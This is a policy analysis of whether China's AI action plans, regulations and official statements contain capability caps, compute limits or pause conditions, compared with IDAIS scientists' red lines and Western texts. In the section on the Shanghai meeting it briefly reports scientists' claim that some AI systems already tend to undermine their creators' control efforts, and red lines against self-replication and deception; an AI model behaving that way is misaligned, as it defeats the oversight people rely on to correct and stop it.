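Terms for resuming development after a pause get the least attention. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that AI companies already have necessary conditions for releasing a model, and urges them to develop these into sufficient ones. A model that fails a necessary condition can't be released, but one that passes may still be held back for another reason. Meeting a sufficient condition entitles the developer to go ahead. Without one, a developer can't tell when a pause will end, and a government has good reason to fear that it never will. The paper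 suggests that experts could agree on such conditions fairly soon, and proposes starting with a survey of AI experts in the United States and China.

I am less sure that agreement is close. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who helps lead China's AI safety association, told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that artificial general intelligence lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Nobody can yet prove that a large model will never help a terrorist in the way a programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm always sorts. Any sufficient condition would therefore have to rest on tests and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

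### The missing limits and their nearest clauses

The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not contain the words "limit", "prohibit", "suspend", "pause" or "halt", and the Chinese text that Huanqiu printed has none of their usual equivalents (限制, 禁止, 暂停, 停止). The word "thresholds" occurs once, in point 5, which calls for lowering "the thresholds of technological innovation and application".

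A word search can miss a limit that the drafters worded differently, so the table lists seven kinds of provision with the plan's closest clause to each.

| Missing provision | Nearest clause | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability cap | Tiered management (point 10) | No tiers, no criteria, no forbidden tier |
| Compute limit | Computing power standards (point 4) | A common measure without a ceiling |
| Pause condition | Emergency response (point 10) | No duty to stop work on a model |
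| Red line | Preventing "misuse and abuse" (point 10) | No forbidden behaviour or ability |
| Licence before training | Traceability of AI services (point 10) | Services in use, not training runs |
| Verification | Mutual recognition of safety assessments (point 12) | No access to laboratories or data centres |
| Penalties | "Strictly enforce data and privacy protection" (point 9) | Data only, and no stated penalty |

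Tiered management comes closest to a limit, because its top tier could be a ban. But the plan only calls on parties to explore the idea, and the closing statement of WAIC 2026, as published by Jiemian, repeated that call a year later.

A commentary on that statement from Fudan University defends this looseness. It argues that fixed rules cannot govern a changing technology, and that tiered management and "agile governance" leave AI room to develop while maintaining security. This is a good argument against a rule that names one technique or chip, but it is weaker against a pause condition, which can stay in force while experts revise the test behind it. The Venice statement provides for such revisions by having experts and safety authorities regularly update their list of verified practices.

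The traceability clause covers the wrong period for licensing training runs. A chatbot company's logs begin with the first customer's question, months after the developer finished training. To trace a training run, an official would need to know which data centre hosted it, how many chips it used and for how long. The plan barely mentions training as an activity. It refers to training data twice, and its only reference to making models is "model generation", in a sentence on data security.

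Emergency response could include switching off a model, but the plan does not mention it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, quotes a 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN. Zhang called for risk warning and response mechanisms, evaluation over an AI system's whole life cycle, and "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Point 10 of the plan has rough equivalents of the first two but nothing like the third.

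The stop button would not have been a full pause condition anyway, because Zhang did not say what makes a moment critical or who would press the button. He was also speaking to a body that deals with war and peace, and in the same passage he warned against autonomous machines that kill, a subject the plan avoids. But with a sentence about a stop button, the plan would at least have called on governments to make sure they can halt a system, which is a large practical task once copies of a model are running in several countries.

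Mutual recognition relies on trust that verification would first have to establish, though it may look like a form of verification itself. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University security centre, Dong writes that scientists would first have to settle which abilities to test and what evidence to require before deployment. They would also need independent checks that don't expose a model's weights or a company's trade secrets. Dong concedes that political questions would remain, such as where to place the red lines and where the test data comes from.

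### Where the text pushes the other way

Point 4 asks parties to "speed up" the construction of clean power, networks, "intelligent computing power" and data centres around the world. Its heading begins with "Accelerating", and point 1 also wants parties to "accelerate" digital infrastructure. (The remaining use of the word concerns technical standards, in point 8.)

The plan promotes computing power both for using AI and for training frontier models, without distinguishing between the two. Much of the computing power in a poor country would go towards running existing models for hospitals, farms or schools, and point 4 emphasises help for the Global South. A compute limit that applied only to the largest training runs could still allow more data centres to be built for these uses.

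Point 2 encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" (大胆尝试探索) and makes no exception for dangerous experiments. Bold experiments would include training a model to improve its own training methods and connecting a model to an automated biology laboratory. The drafters very likely had neither in mind. They were probably thinking of new products and joint research, because the sentence opens with "the spirit of openness and sharing" and leads into a list of ways to promote scientific cooperation. But a developer who objected to a pause could still quote the phrase.

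The same point calls on parties to "reduce and remove technology barriers" (降低和消除技术壁垒). The obvious target is American export controls on chips, which have little to do with the safety of Chinese models. But the wording also covers restrictions imposed for safety. A country's refusal to let a model cross its border because the model was good at designing toxins would be a technology barrier too, and point 2 makes no exception for it.

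Some passages in the plan suggest caution. Point 2 mentions "regulatory coordination", which governments would need for any joint limit, though the phrase appears between references to an "innovation-friendly policy environment" and the commercial use of research results. Point 8 asks parties to "balance technological progress, risk prevention, and social ethics". This is the plan's clearest acknowledgement that progress and safety can conflict, but it appears in a passage on technical standards and leaves whoever writes those standards to decide the balance.

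### Computing standards and efficiency standards

Point 4 of the plan mentions a "unified computing power standard system" (统一算力标准体系) but does not explain the term. The same sentence refers to "interoperable" infrastructure, which suggests common units and technical formats that let customers compare data centres or move work between them. A standard of this kind would not limit how much computing power developers can use.

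A common unit of computing power is still useful to anyone who later wants to set a limit. The computing power used to train a model is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the training run in seconds. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, but each chip performs only 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice because it spends much of its time waiting for data. In 58 days the chips perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. An official who used the rated speed would get 5 × 10²⁵ from the same records.

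That difference could decide a dispute over whether a developer had broken a limit. Numerical precision causes a similar problem, since many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A unified standard could settle both questions in advance.

Some proposals for international limits depend on this kind of bookkeeping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out stages leading to a formal treaty. Early on, governments would track AI chips so that they could verify commitments later, and the United States and China would notify each other before training runs above an agreed threshold. The Oxford statement had already called for governments to monitor large data centres. Point 4 would help the two countries agree on a threshold, because they would first need to count in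 the same way. The plan doesn't set a threshold or provide for notification of training runs.

The energy and water efficiency standards in point 7 are even further from a limit, because they address the resources used per operation rather than the total amount of computing. If a new standard halves the energy that each operation needs, a data centre with the same power supply can do twice as much training. The "efficient algorithms" that point 7 promotes could also weaken a compute limit. Developers could use them to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model as dangerous as one that exceeds the limit today might fall below it in two years.

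Efficiency rules would still require data centres to meter their electricity, and the readings could be useful evidence. The 10,000 chips in the example would draw roughly 10 to 15 megawatts continuously for two months, which is difficult to hide from a power company. An inspector could not tell from the readings whether the chips were being used for training or for ordinary use by customers, and so could use them only to check a developer's other records.

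### A developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a conscientious developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can guide someone with modest laboratory skills through making a biological weapon. The developer then consults the plan for instructions.

Point 10 of the plan calls for a testing and evaluation system, but it does not tell developers to put their models through it and never mentions biology. A developer that tests a model for biological risks has therefore already done more than the plan asks.

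The developer next has to decide how serious the finding is, since the model may have given complete and correct instructions or only saved the tester a few days of library research. Under tiered management, this would presumably be settled by assigning the model to a tier, but the plan doesn't define any.

The plan does not provide a closed channel for reporting dangerous AI abilities. It supports sharing information about safety risks and threats, but it names no recipient and no deadline. If a developer found that its model could help someone make a weapon, a detailed account of how the model helped would itself be useful to a weapon maker. The developer would therefore need to report it privately, not through the "open platforms" that point 10 intends for sharing best practices.

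The last instruction that applies is to "propose targeted prevention and response measures". The developer could propose filtering questions about pathogens, checking users' identities, retraining the model to remove the ability, or deleting the model. All of these are targeted measures, but they leave very different levels of danger. The plan does not specify which to use, require anyone to adopt the proposal, or require the developer to withhold the model in the meantime.

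From this point until the model is on the market, the plan gives no safety instructions. The developer may release the model. It may also publish the weights, which point 5 would encourage unless someone classed them as sensitive, a term the plan does not define. It may immediately start training a larger model on the same data.

The plan applies again once people are using the model. Traceability might show who asked for the recipe, if the developer kept the model on its own servers, and emergency response would cover an outbreak. Both would be valuable, but a pause would have had to come earlier, after the test result and before the release.

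According to Silicon UK, scientists at the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, wrote that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Under that rule the developer would have had to stop, though someone would still have had to define "substantially".

### What scientists asked for in Shanghai that week

The fourth IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before the plan came out. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, hosted it with Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute under Yao. In a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus, the participants wrote that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

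The organisers' summary, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists three requests:

- Governments should require safety assurance from developers of advanced models, with "rigorous safety evaluations, red-teaming, and both pre- and post-deployment monitoring". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.)
- The international community should establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
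- Researchers should develop "Safe-by-Design" systems, which are safe from the start and don't rely on safeguards added later.

NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), an article that a user posted on a Chinese news platform, describes a longer version of the plan that adds third-party assessments before deployment, a way to switch a model off at any time, and a permanent global oversight body. These measures would fill gaps in the plan, but the article is a secondhand paraphrase, and the organisers' summary gives the international body the narrower job of coordination.

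About half of the 32 signatories were from China:

- Tsinghua University: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute: Xu Wei and He Tianxing, who both also teach at Tsinghua
- Shanghai AI Lab: Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie
- CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute: Wei Kai and Hu Naying
- Fudan University: Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong
- Companies: Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the model developer Stepfun, and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI
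- Others: Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI

Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich, also signed. The two signatories from CAICT are the most surprising, because CAICT runs the voluntary commitments of Chinese AI companies and these staff members were asking for compulsory ones. They may have signed in a personal capacity. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, attended the meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

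Few of the Shanghai signatories came from the Chinese companies that would have to obey the red lines. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the Beijing statement in 2024, but nobody from either company is on the Shanghai list.

The scientists' request had also changed. In Beijing, they had wanted to cap capabilities by prohibiting the development of systems that *can* copy or improve themselves without human help, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai red lines apply to what a system *does*, so Concordia AI called them "behavioral". The model in the worked example would break the Beijing rule as soon as the developer saw the test result, but it might satisfy a behavioural rule if it reliably refused to use the capability. This difference may be tolerable for a model on a company's own servers,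 but it matters a great deal when the weights are published, because a user can train the refusals away.

As the organisers summarise it, the Shanghai Consensus has a kind of trigger, a demand for measurement and a body to work on verification. It is incomplete as a restraint provision because it does not set out what a developer must do after its model crosses a line, or when the developer may continue. It still goes much further than the plan, which has a testing system but no provision for acting on the results.

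The plan's drafters can hardly have ignored a statement that appeared a day before their own text, since an official document of this kind would normally have been settled by then. But they had had sixteen months to consider the Beijing red lines. IDAIS reports that the scientists presented those to senior Chinese officials in March 2024 and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". (Jin's description of the Shanghai Consensus as the first global call to keep AI under human control overlooks these earlier statements.)

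Officials heard the case again in July 2025, when the scientists presented the new statement to senior officials and technology executives. On 24 July, during the dialogue, the statement's best-known signatory, Geoffrey Hinton, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen told the visiting experts that AI was a strategic priority for the city's development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). He also spoke of building a governance framework. Concordia AI noted that the official accounts of Hinton's meetings do not show which risks came up.

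In WAIC's main forum, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also proposed red lines. At the safety session, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission praised Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", the idea that safety should advance in proportion to capability. Taken literally, this would require a developer whose safety work had fallen behind to hold back its models until that work caught up. Huo offered it as an example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety and, in Concordia AI's account, did not suggest making it a rule.

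Calls for red lines continued after the conference. In an open letter described in eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, experts called for international rules against the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. They suggested that governments could draft the rules, global forums could endorse them by 2026, and a binding treaty could follow.

IDAIS turned to more immediate dangers at its 2026 London meeting. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of a state's cyberattack abilities, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. The signatories ask states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve their ability to evaluate those models. Tsinghua's summary does not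 mention red lines. Point 10 of the plan already calls for something close to the last request, so the scientists and the plan were closer by 2026, mostly because the scientists were now asking for measures that governments might accept more easily.

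## Do other Chinese rules and later plans contain those limits?

None of China's main AI rules and plans caps a model's capabilities, limits the computing power used to train it, or requires a developer to stop after a bad test result. Chinese regulators can keep an AI service off the domestic market, and research ethics committees can stop certain projects. The texts that deal most directly with weapons and loss of control are not binding.

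| Instrument | In force or issued | Does it bind? | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes | AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Science ethics review measures | December 2023 | Yes | Some research projects |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | Nothing |
| Generative AI security standards | November 2025 | In practice, for public services | Services without the required tests |
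| Cybersecurity Law, new article on AI | January 2026 | Yes, on the state | Nothing by itself |
| 2026 cooperation plan | July 2026 | Not on developers | Nothing |
| Ethics governance action plan | July 2026 | No | Nothing |
| Export controls on AI technology | October 2026 | Registration does; licences are a proposal | Transfers abroad |

### The gate before public release

The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include most chatbots, to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Article 21 lets the authorities suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a breach or the breach is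 serious.

This resembles a licence, but the tests determine what it protects against. They come from three national standards that China finalised in April 2025, including the one that lists 31 risks, headed by "core socialist values". The standards are officially "recommended", but Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China (2025) explained that companies have to treat them as requirements because they must submit keyword lists and evaluation datasets when they register.

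An early technical document behind the main standard mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. These are close to the abilities that scientists wanted to prohibit in their Beijing statement of March 2024. The draft national standard dropped the reference, and AI Safety in China found that the final version did not restore it. A Chinese company can therefore complete the mandatory process without anyone checking whether its model could help make a nerve agent. The removal may reflect the state of the science as much as official priorities, since few laboratories had dependable tests for self-replication at the time.

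### How far the rules reach into training and internal use

The rules cover training only for models that a company intends to offer to the public. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use lawful data sources and to respect copyright and personal information. The standards also require developers to filter training data for the 31 risks and to check artificially generated data for false statements.

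They also require developers to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) on at least 200 examples for each of 31 risks. That makes at least 6,200 examples, which is little work for a company that can train a large model. The draft required 30% of all human labelling to be for security, but the final version lowered this to 3%.

These thresholds govern how much effort a developer puts into making a model behave acceptably, but they don't cap its abilities. The regulator could still use the existing rules to limit abilities, because they already include a list of risks, a duty to filter training data for them and a test before release. If the regulator added dangerous virology to the list, companies would have to start removing it from their training data, and this might not require a new law.

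Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a model far more capable than any on the market, use it internally for a year to write code and design its successor, and never file it with regulators. If the model attacked other people's computers during that year, the attack would break Chinese law, but the measures would not have required anyone to test the model beforehand.

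Open-weight models are harder to regulate. The final standards require models that run on a user's own device to meet the same content requirements as online services. AI Safety in China said this might cover some open models, but that it was unclear how officials would enforce it. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, regulators have no service to inspect.

Some Chinese lawyers favor lighter requirements for open-source models. In May 2025, Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholarly drafts of an AI law, and He Jiaxin proposed that non-profit open-source developers could be exempt from duties such as algorithm registration. To qualify, developers would have to publish risk assessments, take steps against misuse and fix weaknesses that users report. Zhang and He argue that disclosure already gives the regulator the information that registration would. That holds for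 how a model was made, but less so for its dangers, because disclosure doesn't allow anyone to recall the weights if the risk assessment turns out to be wrong.

### Ethics review, the exception for research

One binding text, the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, applies before a product exists. In force on a trial basis since December 2023, the Measures require institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee. Such research needs the committee's approval before it starts, and the committee may later suspend or end it.

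Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health, and developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The second category could cover a large language model, and experts reviewing a project could presumably also ask about biological weapons.

The measures have two weaknesses as a restraint on frontier AI. The first committee belongs to the institution that wants to do the research, much as Shanghai AI Lab's voluntary framework leaves the developer to judge its own model. The list selects projects by their use and social influence, and does not mention weapons-related abilities or the size of a training run. A committee can reject a project, but the measures do not specify which test result would require it to do so.

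### Law and policy on computing power

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new Article 20 commits the state to better ethical norms, risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision. It puts no new duty on AI developers, though ministries could cite it as the legal basis for rules that do.

The same article commits the state to supporting AI research and to building up training data and computing power. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a policy document for the decade to 2035, also seeks more computing power and encourages the use of AI in almost every part of the economy. Because the State Council is China's cabinet, this document carries more weight with ministries than a conference text does. A limit on computing power would have to be written as an exception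 to it.

The draft export controls of October 2026 contain the only large compute threshold in these rules, 10²⁶ operations, and it applies only to exports. A developer could train a model with ten times as many operations and use it inside China.

### What Framework 2.0 adds on severe risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes much closer to the subject. The standards body TC260 and the cybersecurity team CNCERT, both under the CAC, published it in September 2025, seven weeks after the plan. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities also contributed, so it gives a fair idea of what regulators, researchers and companies could agree on.

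The framework's new version pays much more attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than the first version did in 2024. Sheehan and Singer described it as also responding to the worldwide spread of open-source models, to models that reason step by step before answering, and to AI's effects on jobs. Political content remains a central concern. The framework includes a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, while the plan has only the word "controllability" in its preamble.

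The framework and the plan, both published in the summer of 2025, treat open-source models differently. Point 5 of the plan presents openness as a way to cut costs and widen access. The framework also warns that a weakness or dangerous ability in a published model can pass to everyone who builds on it. The framework was written for regulators and engineers in China, while the plan was addressed to foreign governments whose support China wanted.

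The framework also begins to specify the tiered management that the plan only proposed to "explore". It grades risk by factors that include where and how widely people use a system and how advanced it is. Sector regulators are supposed to adapt the grades, so a health authority, for example, could set its own rules for diagnostic software.

This grading works better for products than for frontier models. A hospital system used on a million patients would score high on setting and scale even if its underlying model were ordinary. An unreleased model that could design a pathogen would have a dozen users and no official setting, so only the factor for how advanced it is would raise its grade. It also has no obvious sector regulator. A grade would not restrict anything until a ministry attached a duty to it, and developers could likewise ignore any advice on emergency shutdown until a ministry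 made it mandatory.

Sheehan and Singer thought the framework could preview future technical standards and possibly regulations. TC260's priorities for 2026 give this some support, since they include the classification and grading of AI applications. But the framework's provisions may not all make it into standards. A technical document on generative AI included a passage on frontier risks, which the later national standard left out.

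Shutdown language also appears in a voluntary industry pact on AI agents, which CAICT launched in November 2026 with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others. The pact includes a "circuit breaker" for abnormal behaviour, according to Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

White papers from the State Council Information Office contain a little more. The May 2025 white paper on national security called for AI safety oversight and evaluation, tiered management and rapid response, so Point 10 repeated several ideas that were already domestic policy. The November 2025 white paper on arms control described the risks involving AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and weapons uses) as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believed it was the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger.

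The arms control paper also calls for weapon systems to stay under human control and opposes an AI arms race, while the plan takes no position on military AI. These provisions concern how armed forces use AI, so they would not prevent a civilian laboratory from building a model with military value.

### A power to suspend AI, so far only a proposal

A general AI law would be the natural place for a pause condition. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included preparing a draft of such a law for the legislature. The 2025 plan mentioned only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", and AI Safety in China concluded that the government did not consider the law urgent.

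Zhang Linghan disputed that this was a retreat. In her view, the government was turning to a mix of small, quick rules and changes to existing laws, such as adding driver-assistance systems to the road traffic law, with a comprehensive law perhaps to follow. This approach suits harms from a known activity, but is less suited to a general-purpose model that becomes dangerous before anyone has decided what to use it for, because there is no law on a particular use to amend.

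Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued the opposite later that year. He described the existing rules as fragmented, weakly implemented and unclear about who is in charge. He rejected developing AI first and regulating it later, and wanted one law to cover a system's whole life, from design and training to retirement.

Zhou also proposed a "safety valve" that would give the State Council authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies. He cited scientists who fear that a misaligned superintelligent system could threaten human survival. To prevent abuse, strict criteria would have to be met before any suspension.

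This is the closest to a pause condition among the Chinese proposals for domestic law described here. It specifies who decides and what must stop, and it covers development as well as release. It leaves open which test result would trigger the power, how officials would check that a laboratory had stopped, and when work could resume. To work, it would also need inspectors with access to unreleased models, which the filing system does not provide.

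According to Concordia AI, Zhou treated the valve as a further step after a comprehensive law, and he admitted that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether to have such a law. China would therefore need to agree first on the law and then on the valve. Still, the proposal shows that a scholar at a leading state academy could argue openly for halting AI development in extreme cases, and that he saw this as a power for the central government to hold, not as a foreign demand.

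### The 2026 cooperation plan is weaker than point 10

The government had an opportunity to strengthen the plan's safety clauses in the international texts of July 2026. The 2026 cooperation plan had more official standing than the 2025 plan because government departments issued it in their own names, as Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reported.

The Chinese text in the Beijing News's *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026) has eight chapters. The seventh covers security governance, but it has only three sentences, against six in point 10, and reads like a shortened version of that point. The last sentence, on open platforms and best practices, is almost the same.

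Most of the cuts removed material that a restraint provision could build on. The new text omits risk assessment, tiered management, the testing and evaluation system, secure development standards and traceability. The word for "risk" (风险) doesn't occur in any of the eight chapters. Point 10's goal of raising the interpretability, transparency and safety of AI has become a goal of researching how to raise them.

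The 2026 text also replaces point 10's "threat information" with 网络安全威胁信息, "cybersecurity threat information", so officials probably had ordinary cybersecurity in mind in 2025 too. The same clause still covers emergency response, but now as "cooperation", without the standing mechanisms in the 2025 Chinese text.

Elsewhere, the new plan adds calls for joint work on AI's effects on employment, which the 2025 plan did not address, and for the orderly use of AI agents. Its open-source chapter calls for countries to draft compliance rules and safety guidelines together, a clause missing from some press summaries. None of these additions concerns dangerous abilities or the size of training runs, and the chapter on computing power is about providing more of it to developing countries.

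English accounts revealed little of the difference. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), reprinted from a Chinese telecoms newspaper, summed up the security chapter by its open platforms and its call for international cooperation. Those parts changed least, so a reader comparing only the English summaries could easily conclude that China had repeated point 10.

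### The ethics plan picks up tiered management

Some of what the cooperation plan dropped appeared the same day in the International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the ethics plan calls on countries to act on "categorized and tiered risk prevention and control" and on ethical governance throughout the life of an AI system.

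Both phrases are somewhat stronger than the wording of point 10. The 2025 plan proposed exploring tiered *management*, while the ethics plan calls for using tiers for *prevention and control* (防控), a term Chinese officials also use for epidemics. A system's life cycle includes its training, so the ethics plan at least allows for rules that apply before release. MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* (2026) reported that the ethics plan also proposes different levels of oversight for newer technologies such as AI agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines with a physical presence).

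However, these are product categories, so an agent that books train tickets would belong to the same category as one that searches for weaknesses in power grids, although only the second needs a cap. Neither report mentions a forbidden tier or a threshold at which development must stop.

The industry ministry also undertook to work with international organisations on carrying out the ethics plan, whereas the 2025 plan has no body assigned to it. Xinhua's Chinese-language report describes the follow-up as dialogue, training for developing countries, clearer responsibilities for companies, ethics teaching in schools, and shared tools for explaining models, protecting privacy and correcting bias. Countries are to act according to their own conditions, so each government can decide how strict its tiers should be.

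### Xi's speech and the language of control

Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference has the strongest wording of the three. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". Early warning, which point 10 lacks, is useful because a pause depends on someone noticing the danger before it does harm.

The official English is again a little firmer than the Chinese. In English, countries should "put in place" these systems, while the Chinese original, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), has 推动构建, "promote the building of". The Chinese is stronger elsewhere. Where the English has "strengthen the line of security", the original has 安全底线, a "bottom line" for safety, which suggests a minimum that nobody may fall below. A red line is a similar idea, but drawing one requires specifying what is prohibited,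 which Xi did not do.

Xi's closing remarks come closest to addressing speed. He said that as AI advances faster, governments must judge more precisely how far to regulate and more promptly improve measures against loss of control. He did not say what should happen if safety measures fail to keep up with the technology, which is the situation a pause condition is meant to cover.

Elsewhere in the speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. This fits Chinese policy since the 2023 Initiative, which treats development and safety as goals to pursue together, but it rules out very little. A ministry could cite the speech to support either a strict testing law or a light one, since "precisely" may mean no less regulation than necessary and also no more.

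Chinese ministries take their direction from Xi, so this speech may matter more for future rules than either action plan, even though it is not a law. The table compares all three with point 10, using the published accounts for the ethics plan.

| Element | Point 10 (2025) | Cooperation plan, security chapter | Ethics plan | Xi's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing or detecting risk | Assessment and testing | Absent | Prevention and control | Monitoring and early warning |
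| Tiers | "Explore" | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Emergency response | Present | Present, beside cyber threats | Not reported | Present |
| Human control | Absent | Absent | Not reported | "Always" |
| Malicious use | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Present |
| Cap, compute limit or pause | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Absent |

### A request for graded tests at the UN

The following week, China made a more specific proposal in New York at the first meeting of a UN body on information technology security. Its position paper called for a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risk levels of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

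This restores the "risk levels" that the plan dropped from the 2023 Initiative's language on testing. It also names the type of system and the type of danger, which point 10 does not. If countries agreed on such a scale, they could use it to define a limit, at least for cyberattacks. Cyberattack tests are also more advanced than most, because an examiner can have a model attack a practice network and see how far it gets.

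According to Global Times' summary, the paper sets no consequence for a model that reaches the highest level in the tests. It asks states not to launch cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, which restricts how governments use AI but leaves them free to develop it. It also says every country has the right to choose its own path in developing AI. A government could cite that right to refuse any foreign demand to stop a training run, whatever level its model had reached.

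## What can be inferred from the plan's silence on limits?

The plan's omission of limits on AI development is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because governments rarely include such limits in texts of this kind. China's reaction to the 2026 calls for slower development is better evidence, because by then officials had an actual proposal to answer. Chinese and foreign analysts offer several explanations for the omission, which differ on whether China would accept a fair limit.

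### What a missing clause can prove

The plan's omission of limits on AI development is evidence that Beijing opposes them only if a government that favours limits would be less likely to omit them. Suppose a reader initially puts the probability of opposition at 50%, and assumes that a government opposed to limits would always omit them. If a government that favours limits would also omit them 90% of the time, the omission raises that probability to only about 53%. If it would omit them just 10% of the time, the probability rises to about 91%. The inference therefore depends on how often limits appear in comparable texts, including those written by people who want them.

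### Limits in comparable texts

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, three days before the Chinese plan. It needed no foreign government's agreement, so it could have included limits if it had wanted them. *Winning the Race* sets no capability cap, no ceiling on American training runs and no pause condition. It does warn that the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it assigns a federal centre to test for this. It also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, so its only limits on computing power apply to other countries.

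The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is closer in kind to China's plan because it is a diplomatic text, endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentions problems of control, cybersecurity and biotechnology. It says developers have a strong responsibility to test their models but does not require anyone to stop developing them.

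In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and others joined later, each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them. AI Frontiers described the pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 as closely mirroring the Seoul text. However, the main commitments in the Chinese pledge do not include a promise to abandon a dangerous model.

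The EU AI Act, a law passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A developer that does all this may train a model a hundred times larger, so the threshold is not a ceiling. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, but this power covers release, not training. The largest known Chinese training runs already exceed the threshold, so a Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe takes on duties it doesn't have at home.

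| Text | Kind | Capability cap | Halt | Duty triggered by size | Names severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House plan | National policy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | Diplomatic text | No | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | Company pledge | Each company's own thresholds | Yes | No | In general terms |
| EU AI Act | Law | No | Of release only | Yes | Yes |
| China's plan | Diplomatic text | No | No | No | No |

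Neither of the two government policy texts contains a limit, so the Chinese plan is ordinary in this respect. A government can also leave limits out of one text and support them in another. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, whose declaration set no limits, and six months later co-hosted the Seoul summit, where companies promised to halt in extreme cases. Four texts are a small sample, but they suggest that "nine times in ten" is closer to the truth than "one in ten".

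The plan is unusual only in that it names no severe danger, as the last column shows. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about catastrophic harm less than two years earlier, so the plan could have repeated wording that Beijing had already accepted. This omission partly explains the plan's silence on limits, because the plan identifies no severe harm for limits to prevent.

### How China answered the calls of 2026

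In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to help pace the AI race. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) contrasted the appeal with China's year, which the country had spent closing the gap, building its own governance body and betting on open-source models. No Chinese ministry appears to have answered the letter.

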